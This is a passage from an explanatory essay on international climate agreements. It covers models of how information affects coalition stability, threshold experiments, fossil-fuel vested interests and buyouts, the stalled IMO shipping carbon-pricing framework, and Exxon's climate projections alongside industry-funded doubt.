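The coalition as a whole still does best if each member abates 6, because the parameters still add up to 6. But A would gain nothing, since its benefit would be 1 × 18 = 18 and its cost would be 6² ÷ 2 = 18. If A leaves, B and C abate 5 each and A abates 1, which gives A 11 − 0.5 = 10.5, so A is better off leaving and does.

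B and C don't stay together either. B would get 2 × 11 − 5² ÷ 2 = 9.5 as C's partner, but it gets 10 if nobody cooperates. Pairs that include A also fail, because A would get 2 with C or 4.5 with B, but 5.5 if nobody cooperates. No coalition is stable, so A, B and C abate 1, 2 and 3. Learning accurate information has, by itself, reduced total abatement from 18 to 6 and the joint payoff from 54 to 29.

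Side payments can fix this. All three will stay only if each gets at least what it could get by leaving on its own. Those amounts add up to 51, and together the three have 54. If they share the remaining 3 equally, C pays 12.5, of which A receives 11.5 and B receives 1. Everyone then prefers to stay, and total abatement is 18 again.

The coalition is more stable with the information. Without it, what each country could get by leaving added up to the full 54 the coalition had to share, so the countries stayed only because of the rule that indifferent countries join. If indifferent countries stayed out instead, only two would join and total abatement would be 10. With the information and the side payments, the coalition has 3 more than the sum of what its members could get by leaving.

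But the informed countries need to arrange the payments, and the uninformed ones don't. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures the difficulty of an agreement by the side payments needed to leave nobody worse off than without it. By this measure, information raises the difficulty in the example from zero to 5.5, the payment A needs to cover its loss from joining. In Kolstad's own model, too, uncertainty makes agreement easier.

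The veil of uncertainty is less useful if countries can leave the agreement once the veil lifts. Finus and Pintassilgo also consider the case where countries join before they learn, and assume they can't withdraw afterwards. If they could, A would leave as soon as it learned its parameter. Forethought's proposed promise between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence relies on the same veil and has the same weakness.

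### Three effects of learning

Finus and Pintassilgo separate three things that happen when countries learn their parameters.

The information effect is the ordinary benefit of knowledge. A country or coalition that knows what abatement is worth can choose the right amount.

The strategic effect comes from how countries respond to new information when they aren't all cooperating, and it can be harmful. Suppose that A, B and C are acting alone. If each expects a parameter of 2, they abate 2 each, at a total cost of 6. If they know the parameters, they abate 1, 2 and 3. Total abatement is still 6, but it costs 7, because C is doing work that A could have done more cheaply.

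Under the distributional effect, countries that learn they will get a small share refuse to join. This effect broke up the coalition in the example.

Whether learning helps overall depends on what the countries were unsure about. Here is how full information changes the world's total payoff in their model, compared with no information:

| Countries are unsure about | Without side payments | With side payments |
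|---|---|---|
| How large the benefits are | Helps | Helps |
| Who gets them | Hurts | No effect with 3 countries, hurts with 4–9, helps with 10 or more |
| Both | Hurts with fewer than 29 countries, helps with 29 or more | Helps |

Finus and Pintassilgo think the last row is the closest to climate change, because governments don't know exactly how bad the damage will be or where it will fall. They conclude that the conditions in which learning does harm are "rather an exception than the rule". The exact numbers of countries in the table depend on how they spread the parameters, so there is no reason to expect a real treaty to change at exactly 29 countries.

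Other economists found that better information can do harm even when every country faces the same damage. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) models countries that either abate completely or not at all. A country that pollutes earns 1 and causes damage d to every country, including itself. Coalition members abate only if the damage they would otherwise do to one another outweighs what each would earn by polluting, so the coalition needs at least 1 ÷ d members. It never has more than it needs, because a surplus member could leave and the others would still abate. Fewer countries therefore sign when the damage is worse.

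Suppose there are 20 countries, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the countries know the value, ten join when the damage is mild and two when it is severe. If they don't, they go by the average of 0.3, and four join either way. Knowing the value raises expected membership from four to six. But more countries join when abatement matters least, and the treaty's expected gain to the world falls from 20 to 14.

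This result depends on the choice being all-or-nothing. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries can abate more when they learn that the damage is worse, so information about the size of the damage helps. Their assumption seems closer to climate policy, since a government can choose how many coal plants to close.

The effect of better information also depends on countries' attitudes to risk. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) extends Kolstad and Ulph's model to countries that dislike risk. When countries strongly dislike risk, full information gives the best result for most of the parameter values tested. Ulph and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it took so long to get from Kyoto to Paris, as cautious countries waited to learn more. The timing doesn't fit very well, because the estimated range for climate sensitivity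 hardly narrowed until six years after the Paris Agreement.

Two other studies also weaken the case that ignorance helps. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that negotiating before or after learning made little difference. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, reached much more positive conclusions about learning. They used a more detailed climate model that allowed side payments and included large differences between world regions and uncertainty about both costs and benefits.

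The dispute is partly about small differences between poor outcomes. Kolstad and Ulph point out that Na and Shin's coalition includes every country only because their model has just three. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, the expected coalition size never exceeds three without side payments, regardless of how many countries there are or what they know. With full information and side payments, the coalition can be larger, and it grows with the number of countries. Countries that differ have more to gain from dividing the work, as long as those that gain pay those that lose.

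So for a large treaty, these models give more reason to work on side payments than on forecasts. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that the payments cost nothing to arrange, which they call optimistic. In the three-country example, transaction costs above 3 would eliminate the surplus. Finus and Pintassilgo also assume that the money arrives, but rich countries delivered their promised climate finance late.

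### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

In the models so far, each extra tonne of emissions does a bit more damage. But parts of the climate, such as the polar ice sheets, may have tipping points beyond which they change abruptly. If countries knew exactly where a dangerous tipping point was, free riding would be much less tempting, because one country's failure to do its share could bring disaster on everyone, including itself.

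Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in an experiment published in 2014. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Players in groups of ten could buy chips that stood for abatement. Each player had €20 at stake and another €11 to spend, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged what they would buy, but neither was binding.

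Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay somewhere in a range around 150, with every value equally likely. There were ten groups for each version:

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
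| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The middle column comes from simple arithmetic. In a range ten chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 when €15 is at stake. The chip also pays its buyer €0.05, for a total of €1.55. In a range twenty chips wide, a chip is worth only €0.80, so a selfish player won't spend €1 on it, and success disappeared at just this point.

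Even in the widest range, the ten players together would still gain from buying more chips, because a chip that costs €1 is worth €2 to the group. With a precise threshold, the players need only trust one another to do their share, because nobody gains by falling short. If the threshold is vague, each player does better by free riding on the others' spending.

Real countries, though, start out uncertain and learn as they go. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a longer game with 240 people in 40 groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, the players lost 90% of the money they had left. Before the first and sixth rounds they made proposals and pledges, as in the earlier experiment.

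A quarter of the groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After round five, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range:

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% | 30% |
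| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly made people contribute more. In the last five rounds, groups that received it contributed significantly more than groups that got no warning. It is less certain that the warning made them safer. If it had no effect on safety, a difference as large as the one between 42% and 61% would arise by chance about one time in six. Hurlstone and colleagues expect that a larger experiment would have confirmed the improvement. The rise in contributions makes this plausible, but ten groups per version are too few to tell.

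Groups given the wide warning paid slightly more than groups given no warning but were slightly less likely to succeed, because the warning had ruled out the low thresholds they might have reached by luck. A total of $101 has a 42% chance of being enough if the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only a 24% chance if it is between $84 and $156.

Even with the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 each, that would have guaranteed success. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved each player $2 but left about an even chance of disaster.

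Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold before countries respond. The experiments don't support a general figure, because they measure uncertainty differently. The narrow warning gave a range of 10% either side of $120. In the chip game, the range of 135–165 was also 10% either side of the middle, and every group failed. A player's gain from one more contribution seems a better guide than the percentage. When a fund with the narrow warning stood at $120, another dollar reduced a player's expected loss by about 75 cents and cost about 55 cents, since the player might have lost most of that dollar anyway. With the wide warning and a fund of $110, another dollar reduced the expected loss by about 27 cents and cost about 43 cents.

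Climate science is far from this precise. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the danger threshold for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere is already well inside that range. The surest way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, but by then it may be too late to avoid crossing it.

Communication also helped in some of these games. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players began making their own choices, those who had paid nothing, and so were richer, mostly went on paying less. But in groups that could exchange pledges, the richer players offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and many more groups succeeded. The pledges weren't binding, but all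 the players knew the threshold. In Hurlstone's experiment, the more uncertain the threshold was, the further contributions fell short of pledges.

### Domestic interests and the power to block

All these studies assume that the parties accept the same evidence. The modeller or experimenter tells everyone either the truth or the same range of possibilities, and nobody disputes it. Every party also faces the same uncertainty, so the studies don't test a mediator like the AI delegates in Forethought's proposals, which would help parties who are hiding information from one another.

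In the models, each country is also a single decision-maker with a single payoff, and it signs any treaty that raises that payoff. Real governments face vested interests at home. A treaty can benefit a country as a whole and still ruin its coal companies, which may have more influence over the government than millions of people who would each gain a little. The experiments leave this out too, since each player decides alone what to pay and no player profits from the catastrophe.

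In the models, no country can stop the others from going ahead, either. A country outside the coalition can only free ride, and it wants the coalition to be as large as possible because it benefits from the others' abatement. An oil exporter, by contrast, loses sales when its customers burn less oil. At the COP, it can also object to a text that all the others support.

The veil of uncertainty never covered oil-producing countries very well. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait insisted on consensus before the first COP, they knew they had oil, even though they could not have known exactly how warming would affect them.

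Changing one number in the three-country example shows what a veto does. Suppose A sells fuel to B and C, so its parameter is −1 and each unit of abatement lowers its payoff by 1. A abates nothing. Acting separately, B and C abate 2 and 3. If they cooperate, with a side payment from C to keep B in, they abate 5 each and their joint payoff rises by 6.5, from 18.5 to 25. But total abatement doubles from 5 to 10, so A loses 5.

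If B and C can act without A, they will. If A has a veto, B and C must pay it at least 5 for its consent, which leaves them at most 1.5. A must also believe that they will keep paying after it has given up the veto and its customers have bought electric cars. Better information about the loss would help B and C decide how much to offer, but it would also help A decide how much to spend on stopping the deal.

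## How owners of fossil fuel assets block agreement

Oil exporters lose sales when their customers cut emissions, so they have a reason to try to stop the cuts. Coal companies and the towns that depend on them can have the same reason to fight their own governments' climate policies. Some political scientists think this kind of conflict explains weak climate policy better than free riding does.

### Free riding or conflict at home

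In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) examined statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found surprisingly little evidence of free riding. Governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty restrains free riders. Finland, Norway and Sweden were taxing carbon by 1991, before any climate treaty existed, and no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. If governments held back mainly for fear of free riders, they would wait for a treaty that restrained them. Aklin and Mildenberger think governments respond mainly to fights at home between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy.

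They also point out that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. The US senators who voted 95–0 against a treaty that left out China may have feared free riding, but they could equally have been protecting coal mines and car factories, using China as a convenient argument.

In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg reply that the test doesn't work, because standard models of free riding don't predict that governments will wait or copy one another. In Barrett's simple model, countries outside the agreement still make some cuts for their own benefit, whatever their neighbours do, just as Aklin and Mildenberger observed. These countries are still free riding, because they ignore the benefit to everyone else and so cut too little. Aklin and Mildenberger stand by their view in their answer, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding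 in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

More elaborate models do make a testable prediction. If each extra cut in emissions brings a smaller benefit than the last, a country should do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this on the climate laws of about 200 countries since 1990 and found instead that countries passed more laws after others had passed more. On a ten-point index of policy strictness, a one-point rise in the average elsewhere was followed a year later by a rise of about 0.8 points at home. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from one another whether green investment pays. But these are correlations, and anything that pushed all countries the same way, such as cheaper solar panels, could also produce them.

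In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal studied five states that strengthened their climate pledges in 2022 and found both kinds of reasoning in what their governments said about their motives. The governments talked about collective action more often to foreign audiences than at home, which may reflect diplomatic courtesy as much as their motives.

Both problems are probably real. Domestic conflict can decide what a government wants, and free riding can still limit how much it does. Melnick similarly argues that writers who concentrate on domestic conflict tend not to address how countries affect one another.

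### How assets turn into power

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, offer the most developed account of the domestic conflict. By assets they mean anything that brings its holder an income, including a miner's skills. Their model goes round a loop:

1. Some people own climate-forcing assets, which add to warming, such as oil fields and cattle farms. Others own climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries.
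2. Warming lowers the value of the vulnerable assets. Policies that limit warming protect them, but lower the value of the climate-forcing ones.
3. Value brings political power. Rich owners can pay lobbyists, and governments avoid harming a large industry even if nobody asks them to.
4. The more powerful side gets the policy it wants, which changes the values again at step 2.

Most owners hold a mixture of fossil fuel and other assets, so their incentive to block agreement depends on the balance and how cheaply they can change it. An investment fund can sell its oil shares in an afternoon, but Saudi Arabia can't leave the oil business without a huge loss. Selling doesn't remove the conflict, because the buyer of a coal mine has the same reason to defend it as the seller had.

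A small lead in wealth can grow. Suppose that climate-forcing assets are worth 110 and vulnerable ones 100, that the richer side always gets its way, and that the losing side's assets shrink by 10% each decade. After three decades, the climate-forcing assets are still worth 110 and the vulnerable ones about 73. If the starting values had been swapped, the vulnerable side would have won by the same margin. This is one way entrenchment can happen, in which vested interests grow until they can block change or make it much harder.

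Warming makes its victims poorer, which should weaken them politically, but Colgan and colleagues expect it to make them more active. Their examples include the Californian crab fishermen who sued thirty fossil fuel companies in 2018. Their model doesn't show whether the extra anger outweighs the lost money.

In this account too, money is only part of the explanation. Norway is rich in oil but fairly friendly to climate policy. The Polish town of Bełchatów has about 60,000 people, and its power stations generate a fifth of the country's electricity. Residents venerate the miners' patron saint, and closing the mine would end a way of life as well as 8,000 jobs.

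Colgan and colleagues call politics "existential" when a group could lose all of something central to it. If a tariff makes avocados expensive, shoppers buy something else. A coal town has no such substitute for its mine, and neither do the Marshall Islands for their land, which could disappear under the sea. Two sides arguing over shares can settle on an amount between their demands, but it's hard to find a middle point when the dispute is over whether a mine closes or an island survives.

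### Why a better forecast can harden resistance

Suppose five companies each own a coal plant worth $1 billion, and a proposed law would close one of the plants. Nobody knows which, so each company expects to lose $200 million if the law passes. Lobbying that cuts the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points is worth $20 million to each company, and each would like the other four to pay for it.

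Then a better model of the power grid shows which plant will close. Its owner now has $1 billion at stake and would pay $100 million for the same lobbying even if no one else contributed. The other four owners no longer have a reason to lobby. The total loss is the same, but it now falls on one company, so the opponents no longer have a free-riding problem of their own.

Colgan and colleagues explain the history with a similar idea from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Until the mid-1990s, climate policy posed little threat to fossil fuel companies, so they mostly relied on their importance to the economy and on casting doubt on the science. They fought much harder once the threat became specific.

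Better forecasts can also help supporters of climate policy. With them, owners of coastal property can see what they will lose, and some owners of climate-forcing assets decide to move out of those assets early. Colgan and colleagues call this flipping, and give the example of car makers that used to resist climate policy and now hope to profit from electric vehicles. The outcome depends on which losers are easier to identify and organise. So far that has usually been the fossil fuel side, because the owners of a coal plant are already known, while it is hard to tell today who will lose property in a flood in 2060.

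### How much the owners have at stake

Committed emissions are what existing power stations, factories and vehicles will emit if their owners run them for a normal lifetime. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that these came to about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with another 190 billion from power stations that companies were then planning. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is now under 175 billion tonnes. Since 2019, the plants have emitted part of the estimated total, and owners have built more. In 2024 China began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power, the most in nearly a decade.

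Owners can avoid these emissions by closing plants early or running them less, but then they lose income they were counting on. Economists call an investment that loses its value this way a stranded asset. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the fossil fuel industry would lose $4 trillion if governments met the 2°C target. In 2022, Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimated a smaller loss of $1.4 trillion, because they counted only lost profits from oil and gas production under a plausible tightening of policy. They traced the ownership of more than 40,000 oil and gas fields and found that most of the loss would fall on private investors, largely in rich countries.

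Most of those investors have little reason to lobby against climate policy. In a later study, Semieniuk and colleagues found that the richest tenth of Americans would bear about two-thirds of US losses, but that these losses would be less than 1% of their wealth. The companies' managers and workers have much more to lose than the shareholders.

Some of the most concentrated losses from climate policy would fall on states, which, unlike shareholders, have their own seats in the climate talks. According to the International Energy Agency, state-owned companies hold close to 60% of the world's oil and gas reserves. Saudi Arabia got about 60% of its government revenue from oil in 2024.

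Defending these assets costs very little by comparison. American oil and gas companies reported spending about $150 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $1.4 trillion loss by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Robert Brulle found that industries that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one on US climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016.

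Influence is harder to measure than spending. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure it for the 2009–10 bill that would have capped US emissions, using stock prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose. They estimated that lobbying by both sides together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a large effect, but by their estimate the bill had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying.

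### Why nobody simply buys the owners out

If closing a coal plant costs its owner $10 billion and saves everyone else $30 billion, any payment to the owner between those amounts would leave both sides better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people will find such deals by themselves if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. If this Coase theorem held in politics, powerful groups would never block a change that makes society richer, because the winners could always pay them to step aside.

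Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that the political version of the Coase theorem fails even when nothing hinders bargaining. The state enforces ordinary contracts, but no higher authority enforces the state's own promises, so whoever holds power can break them later. A ruler who gives up power in return for a pension has to trust the new rulers to pay it, and if the ruler stays in power and promises to behave, everyone else has to trust the ruler. Neither side can solve this commitment problem by learning more about the size of the gains from a deal.

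It can ruin a generous offer. Suppose that the government promises the coal company $1 billion a year for twenty years, twice what the company would lose. The company expects a 10% chance each year that a new government will stop paying for good. The expected total, in billions of dollars, is

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ = 7.9

Even without discounting, the promised $20 billion is worth less to the company than the $10 billion it would give up, so it would do better to keep the plant.

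Paying the company everything at once solves its problem but creates one for the public, since the company could take the money and then lobby to reopen. Demolition prevents this for a plant but isn't possible for an oil field. Money also may not make up for a loss of political power. Work by Acemoglu and James Robinson suggests that groups resist change most when it threatens this power, because without it they can't protect their compensation.

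### What happened when governments tried

Britain bought out its slave owners in the 1830s for £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Colgan and colleagues compare this to fossil fuels, and note that in the United States bargaining over slavery failed and ended in civil war.

Germany has done something similar for coal, at a much lower relative cost. Its 2020 law ends coal power by 2038 at the latest. The government agreed to pay the two main lignite companies up to €4.35 billion and promised up to €40 billion for the regions that depend on coal. For plants that burn hard coal, it held auctions in which owners competed to accept the least money for closing, which gave them a reason not to exaggerate their losses. The first auction closed 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, well below the maximum price, and one of the plants was only about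 five years old. Critics of the lignite payments argue that expensive carbon permits would have closed many of the plants anyway.

The German deal was believable largely because companies can sue if the payments stop. The Netherlands instead banned coal power from 2030, mostly without compensation, and a Dutch court rejected the companies' claims in 2022. A government with secure authority at home can sometimes simply impose the loss on owners.

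The record is worse between countries. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní rainforest if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, and the government withdrew the offer. Donors had reason to wonder whether a later president would drill anyway.

Just Energy Transition Partnerships are a newer attempt at side payments. Rich countries and banks promised about $47 billion to South Africa, Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal between 2021 and 2023 to help them move away from fossil fuels. Most of it was loans, which aren't much of a side payment because the borrower has to repay them. Grants made up only about 4% of South Africa's original offer. In March 2025 the United States withdrew from the partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam after a change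 of president. South Africa has also postponed closing three old coal power stations until 2030, though mainly because it was short of electricity.

### The shipping deal

Shipping causes about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, came close to adopting a binding carbon price in 2025. Unlike the COP, the IMO can put a proposal to a vote, with one vote for each of its 176 members.

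Its members had worked out the net-zero framework in technical detail. The draft that the IMO (2025) describes covers ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which emit 85% of the industry's carbon dioxide. It sets two targets for the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy a ship uses, including those from producing the fuel, and both targets tighten over time. For 2030, the easier target is 8% below the 2008 average and the stricter one is 21% below. Emissions between the two targets would cost $100 a tonne, and emissions above the easier one would cost $380 a tonne.

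Take a ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil in 2030 and is still at the 2008 average. It emits about 37,000 tonnes, of which 4,850 fall between the two targets and 2,990 are above the easier one:

4,850 × $100 + 2,990 × $380 = $1.6 million

That is about $43 for each tonne it emits. A ship that beat the stricter target would earn credits to sell. The fees would go into a fund to reward very clean ships and help poorer countries, so the framework included side payments. These may have been too small. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) cites researchers who doubt that the fees would cover even the rewards for clean fuel.

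Here is what has happened to the framework so far, and what comes next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 63 delegations approve the draft; the US walks out |
| October 2025 | Members vote 57–49 to postpone adoption for a year |
| November 2026 | A working group ends without an agreed text |
| 4 December 2026 | The environment committee ends with a three-page outline and no vote on adoption |
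| April 2027 | Talks on a new legal text |
| October 2027 | Four-day committee meeting, after which members could vote on adoption |
| 2030 | Ships start to comply, if members adopt the new text |

Saudi Arabia proposed the postponement in October 2025. Some countries that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Another 21 countries, including Greece and Japan, abstained. The motion needed 54 votes, S&P Global reports, so it would have failed if four of its 57 supporters had voted no.

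Threats probably changed more than four votes. Just before the meeting, the United States listed measures it might take against countries that supported the framework, including visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to its ports, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025). It did the same in 2026. In an interview reported in MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026), Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said she had warned the countries where most ships are registered of consequences worth "billions of dollars". A country that can punish others for their votes can block agreement even when majority voting denies it a veto.

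Supporters still seem to have been the larger group. In November 2026 most of the states that spoke in the working group backed the original design, while a minority, mainly oil producers, pressed for a single target, according to a University College London summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Counting only the states that spoke may overstate the supporters' share, since a country under threat has good reason to keep quiet.

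The outline from the December meeting is much weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a single target would replace the framework's two, then split into two at a later date. The outline doesn't give that date or the level of the target. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an option based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies could keep the returns, so they might profit from missing their targets.

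The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, called the outline "tangible progress" but said it was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). In Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), he defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision would make later work on guidelines and verification harder. He may be right, since the framework would need the cooperation of the countries where ships are registered. But the island states had already given up a flat levy on emissions to get the framework, and now they have to bargain down from that compromise. Tonga said it feared the remaining differences would prove "insurmountable" at the next meeting.

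The shipping companies that would have to pay were not the main obstacle. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that, before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global system. They prefer one set of rules to a patchwork of regional ones, and they can pass most of the cost on to their customers, whereas oil producers cannot pass on their lost sales. This fits the model of Colgan and colleagues quite well.

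The American position only partly fits this explanation. DiBella wants any new rules to accept liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter. In Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026), she also demands voluntary compliance and no IMO fund. Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States mainly objects to a tax that its Treasury would neither collect nor spend. If so, a bigger payment to American gas exporters might not have persuaded the United States to agree.

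Better information might have helped a little with the argument over costs. DiBella's commission puts the cost of the framework at $53–265 billion a year, a range too wide to bargain over easily. Zaritsky and Patrick cite a study for the IMO that put the cost at about $15 a year per American by 2030, or roughly $5 billion in total. But the two sides disagree about whether to have a compulsory charge at all, and a narrower estimate would not change that.

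### Industries that want climate policy

Owners of wind farms and battery factories also have vested interests, which depend on climate policy continuing. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments should create these interests before putting a price on carbon. Economists usually recommend the reverse, because a carbon price cuts emissions at the lowest cost. But a carbon price threatens a few powerful companies and gives everyone else a small benefit. A solar subsidy instead spreads its cost over millions of electricity bills, and the companies that receive it will fight to keep it. Of the countries and regions that had a carbon price by 2013, about two-thirds had supported renewable energy first.

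California began requiring renewable electricity in 2002 and passed a law to limit its emissions in 2006. In 2010, oil companies paid for a referendum to suspend the law. Clean technology investors and environmental groups raised about $31 million to defend it, three times as much as the other side, and won with 62% of the vote.

The approach doesn't depend on settling in advance who wins and who loses. Sabel and Victor, in *Boston Review*, accept that fights over distribution are inevitable but warn that trying to get the politics right first could stall practical work, much as the effort to solve free riding has stalled the global talks.

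Clean industries don't always win, even where they are large. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave generous tax credits to clean energy, and most of the new factories went to districts with Republican representatives. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal all of the credits. In July 2025 Congress ended the wind and solar credits early, though most of the credits for batteries and factories survived. Only two House Republicans voted against the bill. The new industries had had less than three years to grow, while the oil industry had had more than a century.

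Their interests also match the public's only in part. A solar manufacturer gains when customers buy panels, whether or not a coal plant closes as a result. The same is true in shipping. Dominguez takes the many orders for ships that can run on two fuels as a sign that the industry is preparing for the transition, but many of those ships use liquefied natural gas as the second fuel. Their owners now have a reason to support the American demand that the rules accept that fuel.

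China may become the largest test. Clean energy industries made up about a tenth of its economy in 2024, by one estimate, and its shipyards build more than half of the world's new ships by tonnage. China supports the shipping framework. Campaigners quoted in Eco-Business' *Asia urged to put own interests, not geopolitics, first* argue that other Asian shipbuilding countries would also gain from strict rules, because the rules would create demand for cleaner ships. Japan, one of those countries, abstained in the October 2025 vote.

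## How climate evidence is contested and withdrawn

Exxon's scientists predicted global warming about as well as anyone in the late 1970s and 1980s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects 16 temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models the scientists built or ran themselves. It compares each projection with the warming that followed, using the tests that Hausfather and colleagues applied to academic models.

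Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed trend. Twelve passed a second test, which allows for wrong guesses about future emissions. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected this warming.

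In public, ExxonMobil's leaders said nobody could make such forecasts. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 ppm of carbon dioxide. In 1982, Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C. The rule of thumb gives about 1.2°C if climate sensitivity is 3°C.

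An internal Exxon memo from 1988 proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Exxon's own warming projections had an uncertainty of about ±21%, slightly more than the ±16% for academic models, but all of them ruled out zero human-caused warming.

ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge praised its employees' diligence and rejected a claim that it had misled investors. But that case concerned how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and the judge wrote that he wasn't absolving it of responsibility for climate change. The company's claim that it published its research is better supported, since five of the 12 documents containing projections are peer-reviewed papers.

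Exxon's managers would have learned little from a better forecast that their own staff hadn't already told them. The staff had even estimated how much carbon people could burn without exceeding 2°C of warming, and their range overlaps with recent estimates. The company therefore knew roughly how much of the world's fossil fuel a serious climate policy would leave in the ground.

### How organised doubt works

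Other companies also paid to spread doubt about climate science. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, spent the 1990s arguing that the science was unsettled. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft paper that the basic science was well established and the main contrarian theories were unconvincing. The coalition removed the part about the contrarian theories before circulating the paper. In 1998 a group that included Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to make doubt about climate science part of conventional wisdom. They proposed recruiting scientists who were new to the public debate and training them to talk to journalists.

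People who want to spread doubt have an easier job than the scientists they oppose. They can blame the sun one year and faulty thermometers the next, because their claims don't have to be consistent. They can also benefit from delay without winning the argument, since a coal plant keeps earning income while it stays open.

In a 2017 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues measured how misinformation affects people's beliefs about the scientific consensus on climate change. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. People who instead saw a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists, lowered theirs by about 9 points. Those who saw both ended up almost where they had started, but those who were also warned in detail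 about the petition before seeing it kept about two-thirds of the gain.

The effect on laws is much harder to measure. In 2025, about a hundred researchers published *Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment*, and the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies misinformation, published a review of 300 studies. These reviews show convincingly that companies and their allies funded misleading messages, and that the messages have moved from denying warming to attacking the solutions. They provide much less evidence about which laws would have passed without those messages.

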